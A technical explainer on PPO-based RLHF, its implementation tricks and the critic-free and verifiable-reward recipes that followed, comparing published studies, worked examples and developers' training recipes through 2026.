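# PPO implementation tricks for RLHF: what still matters after the move to other training recipes

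## PPO-based RLHF and the recipes that followed it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation. Most early RLHF systems used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for the last stage of this training. PPO's formulas fit on one page, but a working version for language models requires many small choices that the formulas leave open, such as how to initialize one of the networks, how to scale the rewards, and how strongly to hold the model near its starting point. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers recorded dozens of these choices, and the success of a run seemed to depend on them. Many developers have since moved to other recipes, where a recipe is the full combination of reward source, baseline,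 update rule and settings in a training run. Whether an old choice still matters depends on which part of the recipe it served.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early pipeline, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. Second, contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training loss treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first. Third, the team used PPO on 31,000 unlabeled prompts to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the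 reward model scores highly. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### One PPO training step

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained in this last stage is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Each token is an action, $a_t$, and the prompt plus everything written so far is the state, $s_t$. A response sampled from the policy for training is a *rollout*. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats PPO as the most complex of the algorithms he covers, mainly because it trains a second large network alongside the policy.

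At the start of each step, the policy samples a response $y$ to each prompt $x$ in a batch, and the reward model gives every finished response a single score, $R(x,y)$. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* of his accompanying course that the code has to store several quantities at this point and keep them fixed, including the probability the policy assigned to each token when sampling it. Later parts of the step compare newly computed values with the stored ones.

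The score alone would be a risky target. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a *KL penalty*, a cost on the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The cost applies at every token, while the score arrives only at the last token, $T$:

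$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & t < T \\ R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_T & t = T \end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. A token receives a penalty if the policy assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does, and a small bonus if the policy assigns it a lower one. The difference of log-probabilities is one of several estimators of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the per-token terms sum to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the full response, which is the penalty in the objective of Ouyang and colleagues.

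The next task is to decide which tokens deserve credit. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, compute the direction in parameter space that would make each sampled token more likely and multiply it by a number for how well things turned out. The total reward could serve as that number, but it is noisy. A reward of 0.9 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$, a guess at what the policy usually earns from that point, removes much of the noise. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as the guess does not depend on the token in question, because

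$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting the baseline gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better a token did than the baseline. Its sign gives the direction of the update.

In PPO the baseline comes from a *critic*, also known as a value model. This network, usually a language model itself, predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the rollout will bring. Its last layer, the *value head*, turns the network's internal state into one number, $V(s_t)$. Most PPO implementations convert these numbers into advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots:

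$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The term $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's value estimate after one more token, plus any reward at that token. The value after the last token is zero. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1, but language-model training normally sets it to 1. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term remains, so a token's advantage depends on the critic's estimate for the next state. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from that token onward, called the *return*, minus $V(s_t)$.

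With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is, but it includes the noise of the whole remaining response. With $\lambda = 0$, the noise is low, but any error in the critic biases the estimate and so affects the policy. The GAE paper treats bias as the more dangerous problem because more samples average out noise, while a biased method can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited data. Values between 0 and 1 trade bias against noise, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

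The critic learns alongside the policy. Its target is the advantage plus the old prediction, which at $\lambda = 1$ is simply the observed return, and its loss is the squared error:

$$\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t), \qquad L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t)^2\big]$$

The code holds $\hat{G}_t$ fixed while it adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$. Otherwise the critic could shrink the error by moving the target.

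Last comes the update of the policy. Sampling is expensive, so PPO may take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and the objective corrects for the mismatch with a probability ratio. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the clipped form:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

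*Clipping* limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient for a token with a positive advantage becomes zero once the token is over 20 per cent more likely than at sampling time. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the token is over 20 per cent less likely. The minimum in the formula keeps the limit one-sided. If a token with a positive advantage has become *less* likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other tokens, the gradient still pushes its probability back up. If a run takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is still 1 at that step, so clipping has no effect.

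The PPO paper tested clipping in experiments that are small by today's standards. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds per task and policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while clipping at 0.1 and 0.3 scored 0.76 and 0.70. Without clipping or any penalty, the score was −0.39, worse than a random policy, because of a collapse on one task. These results are decent evidence that a method that reuses its data needs some limit on the update, but little evidence that 0.2 is the right limit for a language model.

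The same experiments tested a KL penalty, which scored between 0.62 and 0.74 and is easy to confuse with the one in RLHF. The penalty in the PPO paper measures distance from the previous iteration's policy and was an alternative to clipping. The RLHF penalty measures distance from a reference model that normally stays fixed for the whole run. PPO-based RLHF uses both clipping, to restrain how fast the policy changes, and the RLHF penalty, to restrain how far it changes in total.

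### A four-token example

Suppose the policy writes a response of four tokens. The KL costs, with $\beta$ already multiplied in, are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The reward model scores the response at 1.0, and the critic's value at the first token is 0.6. Let $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. The first token's return is the final score minus all four costs:

$$1.0 - (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.04) = 0.90$$

Its advantage is $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$. The response went better than the critic expected, so the update makes the first token more likely. To fill in the remaining rows, let the critic's later values be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

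| Token | KL cost | Shaped reward $r_t$ | Return | Critic's value | $\delta_t$ | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The four $\delta$ values sum to 0.30, as they must given the cancellation at $\lambda = 1$. The first token's advantage would be 0.08 with $\lambda = 0$ and about 0.28 with $\lambda = 0.95$. Over four tokens, the default of 0.95 gives nearly the same advantage as $\lambda = 1$, but over thousands of tokens the difference is large. The critic predicted 0.60, but the return was 0.90, so the squared error is 0.09 and the critic's update raises the prediction.

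If the first token had a probability of 0.50 at sampling time, its term in the clipped objective starts at $1 \times 0.30$ and grows with the ratio until the token's probability reaches 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2 and the term is 0.36. Increasing the probability further does not raise the term. The same calculation applies to the other three tokens, with their smaller advantages. The critic therefore allows different tokens in one response to receive different amounts of credit, even though the reward model scored only the whole response.

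PPO-based RLHF needs a lot of memory because it holds four models at once: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter policy in 16-bit precision, Lambert estimates about 14 GB for each model, or 56 GB in total, before counting gradients, optimizer states and activations. Training updates only the policy and the critic. The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all their policies, including the one with 175 billion parameters, and initialized the critic from the reward model. Some implementations avoid a separate critic network by adding a value head to the policy network, so that the policy and critic share most of their weights.

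### GRPO, RLOO, rejection sampling and verifiable rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. Lambert traces it to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the other responses in the group take over the critic's job of showing what an ordinary result would be:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

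If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful response gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage, so useful reasoning and pointless steps in the same answer receive equal credit. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. GRPO then uses the same ratio and clipping as PPO, but the standard version adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages.

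REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is a closely related *critic-free method*, meaning a policy-gradient method whose baseline comes from sampled rewards and not from a trained critic. REINFORCE is the plainest algorithm of the family: reward minus baseline, times the gradient of the log-probability, with no ratio and no clipping. RLOO samples $K$ responses per prompt and uses as the baseline for each one the mean reward of the *other* $K-1$:

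$$\hat{A}_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

In the example of one success in four, the success gets 1 and each failure −0.33. RLOO leaves each response out of its own baseline so that the baseline does not depend on that response, and subtracting it therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. Lambert shows that if GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor of $G/(G-1)$. In this example, multiplying GRPO's 0.75 and −0.25 by 4/3 gives RLOO's 1 and −0.33.

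Rejection sampling replaces the policy gradient with supervised fine-tuning. The model writes many responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the best ones. The successful cases that Lambert knows of used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The best responses can be the top one for each prompt or the top ones in the whole pool. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, selecting from the whole pool takes two responses from one prompt and none from the prompt whose best response scored only 0.6. He considers rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, with no canonical implementation. Best-of-N sampling also scores multiple responses, but it shows the user the top-scoring one without updating the model's weights.

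Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known answer; for a coding problem, it runs unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. The Tülu 3 team, which included Lambert, coined the term. The team had first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but dropped the phrase because a coding task can have many correct solutions. An automatic check gives the policy less opportunity to exploit scoring errors than a learned reward model does, but it works only for tasks with a testable result, which excludes tasks such as explaining opportunity cost well.

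### Three changes that often come together

PPO with human preferences and GRPO with verifiable rewards are often presented as successive generations, partly because GRPO and verifiable rewards became popular around the same time. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026), the open-source community's broad move away from critics began with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO that also helped make verifiable rewards famous. A developer who copied the recipe changed both the source of the reward and the way of estimating the baseline, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which change helped.

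Three decisions are at work, and each can vary while the others stay put. The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check. The baseline can come from a critic or from other sampled responses. And the policy can learn from all its responses, good and bad, or only from the best. Most combinations are workable, and several have well-known examples:

| Recipe | Source of the reward | Baseline | Responses the policy learns from |
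|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Reward model | Critic | All |
| PPO with verifiable rewards, as in Tülu 3 | Automatic check | Critic | All |
| GRPO or RLOO with a reward model | Reward model | Other responses to the prompt | All |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1 | Automatic check | Other responses to the prompt | All |
| Rejection sampling with a reward model | Reward model | None | Best-scored only |
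| Rejection sampling with a checker | Automatic check | None | Correct only |

The second row shows most clearly that the choice of reward is separate from the choice of baseline. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team used a simple PPO trainer to reward correct answers, and VinePPO had already applied a PPO-based algorithm to binary rewards on school and competition mathematics. Wei and colleagues train the same 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct final answer, and vary whether the advantages come from a critic or from a group. Both arms use the same policy objective, which ignores tokens whose probability ratio leaves a set range, instead of PPO's clipped objective. "PPO" in their paper therefore means critic-based advantages. Elsewhere it may mean the clipped objective or the whole four-model setup, so anyone claiming that PPO is obsolete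 needs to specify which meaning they intend.

Rejection sampling uses the supervised learning loss, so the third decision looks like the largest change, though the difference is smaller in at least one case. If the reward is 1 or 0, there is no baseline, and training takes a single gradient step on fresh samples, the policy gradient weights each correct response by 1 and each incorrect one by 0. Apart from a scale factor, this is the gradient of fine-tuning on the correct responses alone. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline gives incorrect responses negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely. Rejection sampling has no such signal, and it has no critic, advantage or clipping range to tune.

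Memory use shows the same independence. Lambert's four models take 14 GB each. PPO with an automatic check needs no reward model, and GRPO with a reward model needs no critic, so each holds three models, or 42 GB. GRPO with an automatic check holds two, and dropping the KL penalty as well, as many reasoning recipes do, leaves only the policy.

An implementation trick matters only while the recipe keeps the part it was designed for. If a recipe has a critic, advice on training one applies to a coding agent with unit-test rewards just as it did to InstructGPT. Advice on controlling the scale of a reward model's scores matters much less when every reward is 0 or 1, even if the algorithm is still PPO. Some tricks depend on two parts. InstructGPT started its critic from the reward model, but automatic checks don't provide a reward model to start from. The Tülu 3 team still started its critic from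 a reward model in a run whose rewards came from checking answers.

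## What the catalogues of PPO details recorded

PPO's formulas leave small choices to the code, and a programmer who works from the paper alone will make different ones without noticing. Several groups therefore went through the code line by line and published catalogues of these choices. The catalogues are the main record of the old tricks, but the groups tested some entries carefully and others not at all.

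### Choices hidden in the code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how much such choices can matter by comparing PPO on simulated robots with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the older and more computationally demanding algorithm that PPO simplifies. OpenAI's PPO code contained nine additions that the PPO paper described barely or not at all, including reward scaling, a decaying learning rate and a particular way of initializing the networks. The team ran both algorithms with and without such additions and trained at least 80 agents for each result. On a two-legged walking task, PPO without the additions scored 2,735, no better than TRPO's 2,791. With the additions, PPO scored 3,292 and TRPO 3,050. On a humanoid robot, TRPO with the additions beat PPO with the additions by 1,030 to 806, though the team had searched for the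 best combination of additions for TRPO and used OpenAI's standard set for PPO.

An *ablation* switches a component off to see what it contributes. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to do a full ablation of only four additions, training agents with all 16 on-off combinations. Reward scaling, the decaying learning rate and the initialization each made a clear difference. They found no such effect for value clipping, which limits how far the critic's predictions can move in one update.

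For *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Shengyi Huang and four co-authors tried to reproduce OpenAI's official PPO exactly rather than run ablations. They first had to decide which version was official, because OpenAI had revised its code several times and the scores had changed with it. On the Atari game Breakout, the reported score was about 275 for the original code, 114 for the October 2018 version and 409 for the last version, from January 2020, which Huang's team ran themselves.

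Some of the 37 details are tiny. The optimizer, Adam, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant called epsilon. OpenAI set epsilon to 0.00001, a thousand times PyTorch's default, without mentioning it in the paper or making it an adjustable setting. Huang's team copied that value. To stay faithful to the old results, they also copied value clipping, even though a 2021 study by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that it hurt performance. Only 13 of the 37 details apply to every task. Most of the others deal with video frames, robot joints or recurrent networks, which the usual RLHF setup doesn't have.

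### Three studies on language models

Huang next applied the same method to RLHF. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt the code that OpenAI had released with its first RLHF paper on language models in 2019. In the tasks they chose, a GPT-2 model reads 64 tokens of text and continues it with 24 tokens in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Running OpenAI's code for comparison was difficult because it depended on an outdated version of TensorFlow and worked on only one type of rented machine, with eight 32-gigabyte GPUs. Some of OpenAI's data had disappeared or become corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets.

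The new code's learning curves were nearly identical to the old code's. The team listed 20 details: six general ones, three about the reward model and 11 about training the policy. They did not try to reproduce OpenAI's summarization experiments from the same paper, because one run took almost four days and training was brittle. In the run they did attempt, the reward rose but the summaries showed clear signs of overfitting.

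In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarization work on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries added by the posts' writers. They trained Pythia models, an open family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. Using a single rate makes it less likely that lucky tuning explains their results.

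PPO training covered a million summaries of at most 53 tokens each. When GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with the human ones, it chose those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80 per cent of the time. The two larger models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Part of PPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning came from length, since the PPO models wrote longer summaries and GPT-3.5 tended to choose those. PPO still did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

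They also reported failures, including two 1-billion-parameter runs that drifted far from the reference model. These runs earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The reward model may explain much of this. At this size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of comparisons, which is worse than chance, compared with 73 and 77 per cent at the two larger sizes. Because the reward models grew along with the policies, the rise in win rate with size combines the effects of both.

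Both reproductions had a fixed target. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, instead wanted a version of PPO that would train stably. They added and removed tricks while training a 7-billion-parameter chat model on questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. To save time, they ran most comparisons on a subset of their Chinese data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare the methods.

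The reward curve was unreliable because in plain PPO the reward kept rising after human raters and GPT-4 had stopped seeing improvement. The researchers therefore tracked the KL divergence from the supervised model, the length of the responses and their *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds its own text highly predictable. A collapsing policy wrote longer and more formulaic answers. By these measures, limits on the policy mattered most. A KL penalty kept training stable for longer than any rescaling of the rewards did. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, could have a similar effect, but a 10 per cent change in one threshold made training fail.

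Zheng and colleagues combined their preferred settings into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalizes and clips the rewards, adds a KL penalty, and trains the critic before the policy changes. It also clips gradients and the value loss, keeps the store of past samples small, and mixes in pretraining text. PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmful topics, human raters preferred its answers 62 per cent of the time and the supervised model's 5 per cent of the time. On prompts about helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent.

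These ratings are good evidence that this kind of RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, but much weaker evidence for the individual tricks, because the raters never compared PPO-max with plain PPO. The evidence for preferring PPO-max to plain PPO comes from the training curves, and the team acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than for final performance.

### Ablations, informal tests and copies

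Matching the old learning curves shows that a list of details is sufficient to reproduce a result, but not that each detail is necessary, since the curves might look much the same with half the details missing. Testing which ones are necessary requires training again without them. Twenty on-off choices allow 1,048,576 combinations, before any repeats with other random seeds, so every team left many details untested.

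Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which here means rescaling the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, by training models of all three sizes with and without it. The models with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but performed about the same as the others once the team controlled for length. This is decent evidence about one task with one judge, and it gives little reason to use the trick. Of the 25 numbered details in the paper, six concern PPO itself, and reward whitening is the only one of the six that the team ablated.

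The comparisons by Zheng and colleagues cover many more details but are less conclusive, because the runs were short and the team judged them mostly by their curves. Some results conflicted with the earlier work on robots. Engstrom and colleagues had found that reward scaling made a clear difference, but Zheng and colleagues saw the same training pattern with and without it. They also kept gradient clipping in PPO-max, even though they could hardly distinguish runs with different clipping limits.

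Scaling log-probabilities by the sampling temperature has weaker support. The temperature controls how random the sampling is, and OpenAI's code divides the model's raw token scores by it before computing log-probabilities. The Hugging Face team found that without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse, but they call this "an informal test" and give no figures. The reasoning for the step is stronger than the experiment, because without the division the code would use probabilities from a different distribution than the one that produced the tokens.

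Many other details were copied from earlier code. The Hugging Face team set the value head's weights to zero because OpenAI had done so, and reported no run with another setting. Value clipping was in OpenAI's PPO code for games and robots, then in its 2019 RLHF code, and both reproductions copied it from there. PPO-max has it too. Of the three language-model teams, only Zheng and colleagues report varying it, and they found that it conflicted with changes to the advantages. Huang suspected that one choice in OpenAI's code, shuffling the dataset with the same random seed in every process, was a bug.

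Huang and colleagues could not always copy OpenAI's setup and sometimes had to guess. OpenAI's summarization model always finished within 48 tokens, and they suspected that the code sampled a fixed number of tokens, cut each response at its end-of-text marker and gave a score of −1 to any response that lacked one. The year before, the Hugging Face team's catalogue, which Huang also led, had cited the same public code as an example of sampling that stops at the marker. The two catalogues disagree about how the code samples, but the remaining text is the same either way, so the difference matters little.

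The best-measured detail in the 2023 study is the difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam. The Hugging Face team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each version. After two epochs, PyTorch's Adam had moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by approximate KL divergence. The largest increase in any token's probability was 1.81 times with PyTorch and 1.23 times with TensorFlow. Using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch lowered the PyTorch figure to 1.25.

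The cause lies in how the two libraries apply epsilon. At step $t$, PyTorch's formula is equivalent to TensorFlow's with epsilon multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t},$$

where $\beta_2$ is the decay rate of Adam's running average of squared gradients. With the usual value of 0.999, the factor is about 0.03 at the first step, so the constant in the denominator almost vanishes and the early updates can be much larger. The effect on final results is less clear than the effect on the first updates. Performance was roughly the same for the smallest GPT-2, while the larger GPT-2 XL showed bigger spikes in KL divergence with PyTorch's version.

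The table lists the main details from the three studies. In the last column, "training curves" means a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, and "reasoned" means an argument from how the code works, with no experiment.

| Detail | Purpose | Part of the recipe it presupposes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the critic from the reward model | Gives the critic a head start | Critic and learned reward | Training curves: similar results from a supervised model |
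| Set the value head to zero | Makes every first prediction zero | Critic | Copied |
| Pretrain the critic | Steadies the first policy updates | Critic | Training curves |
| Clip the value loss | Limits jumps in the critic's predictions | Critic | Mostly copied |
| Set λ to 0.9 or 0.95 | Reduces noise in the advantages | Critic and short responses | Mostly copied |
| Center the reward model's scores | Gives the scores a known zero point | Learned reward | Copied |
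| Whiten rewards | Keeps rewards on a steady scale | Learned reward | Ablation: no clear benefit |
| Whiten advantages | Keeps the size of updates steady | None of these | Training curves |
| Give −1 to responses with no end marker | Avoids meaningless scores and discourages long responses | Learned reward and short responses | Guess about OpenAI's code |
| Apply a KL penalty at each token | Holds the policy near the reference model | Learned reward, for its main purpose | Training curves |
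| Divide token scores by the temperature | Matches log-probabilities to the sampling | None of these | Informal test |
| Disable dropout, which switches off random units | Makes token probabilities repeatable | None of these | Reasoned |
| Use different tokens for padding and for the end of a response | Lets the model learn when to stop | None of these | Reasoned |
| Use TensorFlow's version of Adam | Restrains the first updates | None of these | Measured |

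### Small models, short responses and learned rewards

None of the comparisons used a policy much larger than 7 billion parameters, and the problems didn't consistently get better or worse with model size. The collapse into text without spaces occurred only in the smallest Pythia models, but the problem with Adam was worse in the larger GPT-2 model. A developer training a 70-billion-parameter model couldn't tell from these studies which problems to expect.

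The responses in the two reproductions were also very short, which matters most for the critic. In GAE without discounting, the last token's $\delta$ has a weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$ in the first token's advantage, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so the weight is about 7 per cent for a 53-token summary. For a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, it would be practically zero, and the first token's advantage would depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Zheng and colleagues worked with chat responses and allowed up to 2,048 tokens in their final evaluation, but they took their λ of 0.9 from earlier implementations.

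All three studies trained against learned reward models, and some of the tricks may have helped only because those models were easy to exploit. When Zheng and colleagues examined the cases in which their Chinese reward model disagreed most with people, they found that it favored longer answers, often with invented facts. A KL penalty guards against such errors, so it can look essential in these studies and still be unnecessary when a program checks the answer. None of the studies included a run with automatically checked answers, so they don't show which tricks would still help without a learned reward model. They also didn't test a critic-free policy-gradient method, so they don't show whether the critic improved results enough to justify the memory it used.

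## Which developers changed recipe, and why

Wei and colleagues trace the open-source community's move away from critics to DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Individual developers' reports show that they did not all follow this pattern. Meta replaced PPO with a form of supervised training on preference pairs six months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. ByteDance published a critic-based recipe three months after DeepSeek-R1. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, trained with GRPO and then returned to a critic in June 2026.

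### The recipes in the technical reports

Meta's July 2023 Llama 2 paper describes five successive versions of its RLHF chat model. The team used only rejection sampling for the first four, then ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model for the fifth. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate responses, and the smaller models were trained on the ones the reward model picked. At first, each round used only responses from the previous round's model. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, so the team added the best responses from all earlier rounds back into the data.

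For Llama 3, in July 2024, Meta kept rejection sampling and dropped PPO. The team ran six rounds of training after pretraining. Each round began with rejection sampling, typically from 10 to 30 responses per prompt by the best model so far. The team then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have already compared. If $y_+$ is the preferred response and $y_-$ the rejected one, the loss is

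$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO needs no critic and no sampling during the update. Meta's team wrote that it had also tried PPO, and that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is the clearest case of a large developer leaving PPO and giving a reason, although the statement includes no figures.

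DeepSeek changed the baseline almost a year before it changed the reward. In February 2024, it used GRPO with a learned reward model for DeepSeekMath. For DeepSeek-R1, it combined GRPO with automatic checks on reasoning problems and used reward models for more general requests. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax kept GRPO's group baseline but changed the update rule, Qwen with GSPO and MiniMax with CISPO.

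Some developers kept the critic and changed the reward. The Allen Institute for AI did so in November 2024 with Tülu 3. ByteDance followed in April 2025 with VAPO, a PPO-based method for long mathematical reasoning, demonstrated on an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. More recently, *T1* (2026) used PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy to train an agent that works in a computer terminal.

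| Date | Developer and model | Source of the reward | Baseline | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Reward model | Critic | PPO |
| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | Reward models | None, then critic | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath | Reward model | Group | GRPO |
| July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3 | Reward model for selection, then preference pairs | None | Rejection sampling, then DPO |
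| November 2024 | Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 | Preference pairs, then automatic check | None, then critic | DPO, then PPO |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Automatic checks, plus reward models for general requests | Group | GRPO |
| April 2025 | ByteDance, VAPO research run | Automatic check | Critic | PPO variant |
| June 2025 | MiniMax, MiniMax-M1 | Automatic checks and a model acting as judge | Group | CISPO |
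| July 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3 models | Verifier's score | Group | GSPO |
| February 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5 (reasoning stage) | Automatic checks and judge models | Group | GRPO variant without a KL penalty |
| June 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (long agent tasks) | Success at the task | Critic | PPO or a close variant |
| September 2026 | T1 terminal agent | Task reward, binary in one campaign and dense in another | Critic | PPO |

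Six of these 12 recipes use a critic for at least part of training, and three of the six date from 2025 or later. The table isn't a random sample, so we can't infer much from that share, but the dates show that GRPO did not simply replace PPO. The reward source changed more consistently. From late 2024 on, every recipe in the table includes some way of checking answers or task success, whichever baseline it uses.

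The table also leaves out the developers of many of the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the baseline, update rule or settings they use to train their current flagship models with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT shows that OpenAI used PPO in 2022, but neither that paper nor the company's silence since then is evidence of whether it still does.

### What a critic costs

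Developers who dropped the critic most often cited memory as a reason, but estimates of the saving differ. Lambert counts only weights, and by that measure removing the critic from a four-model setup saves one quarter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the saving at close to half of the run's memory. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a critic essentially doubles the memory used in training.

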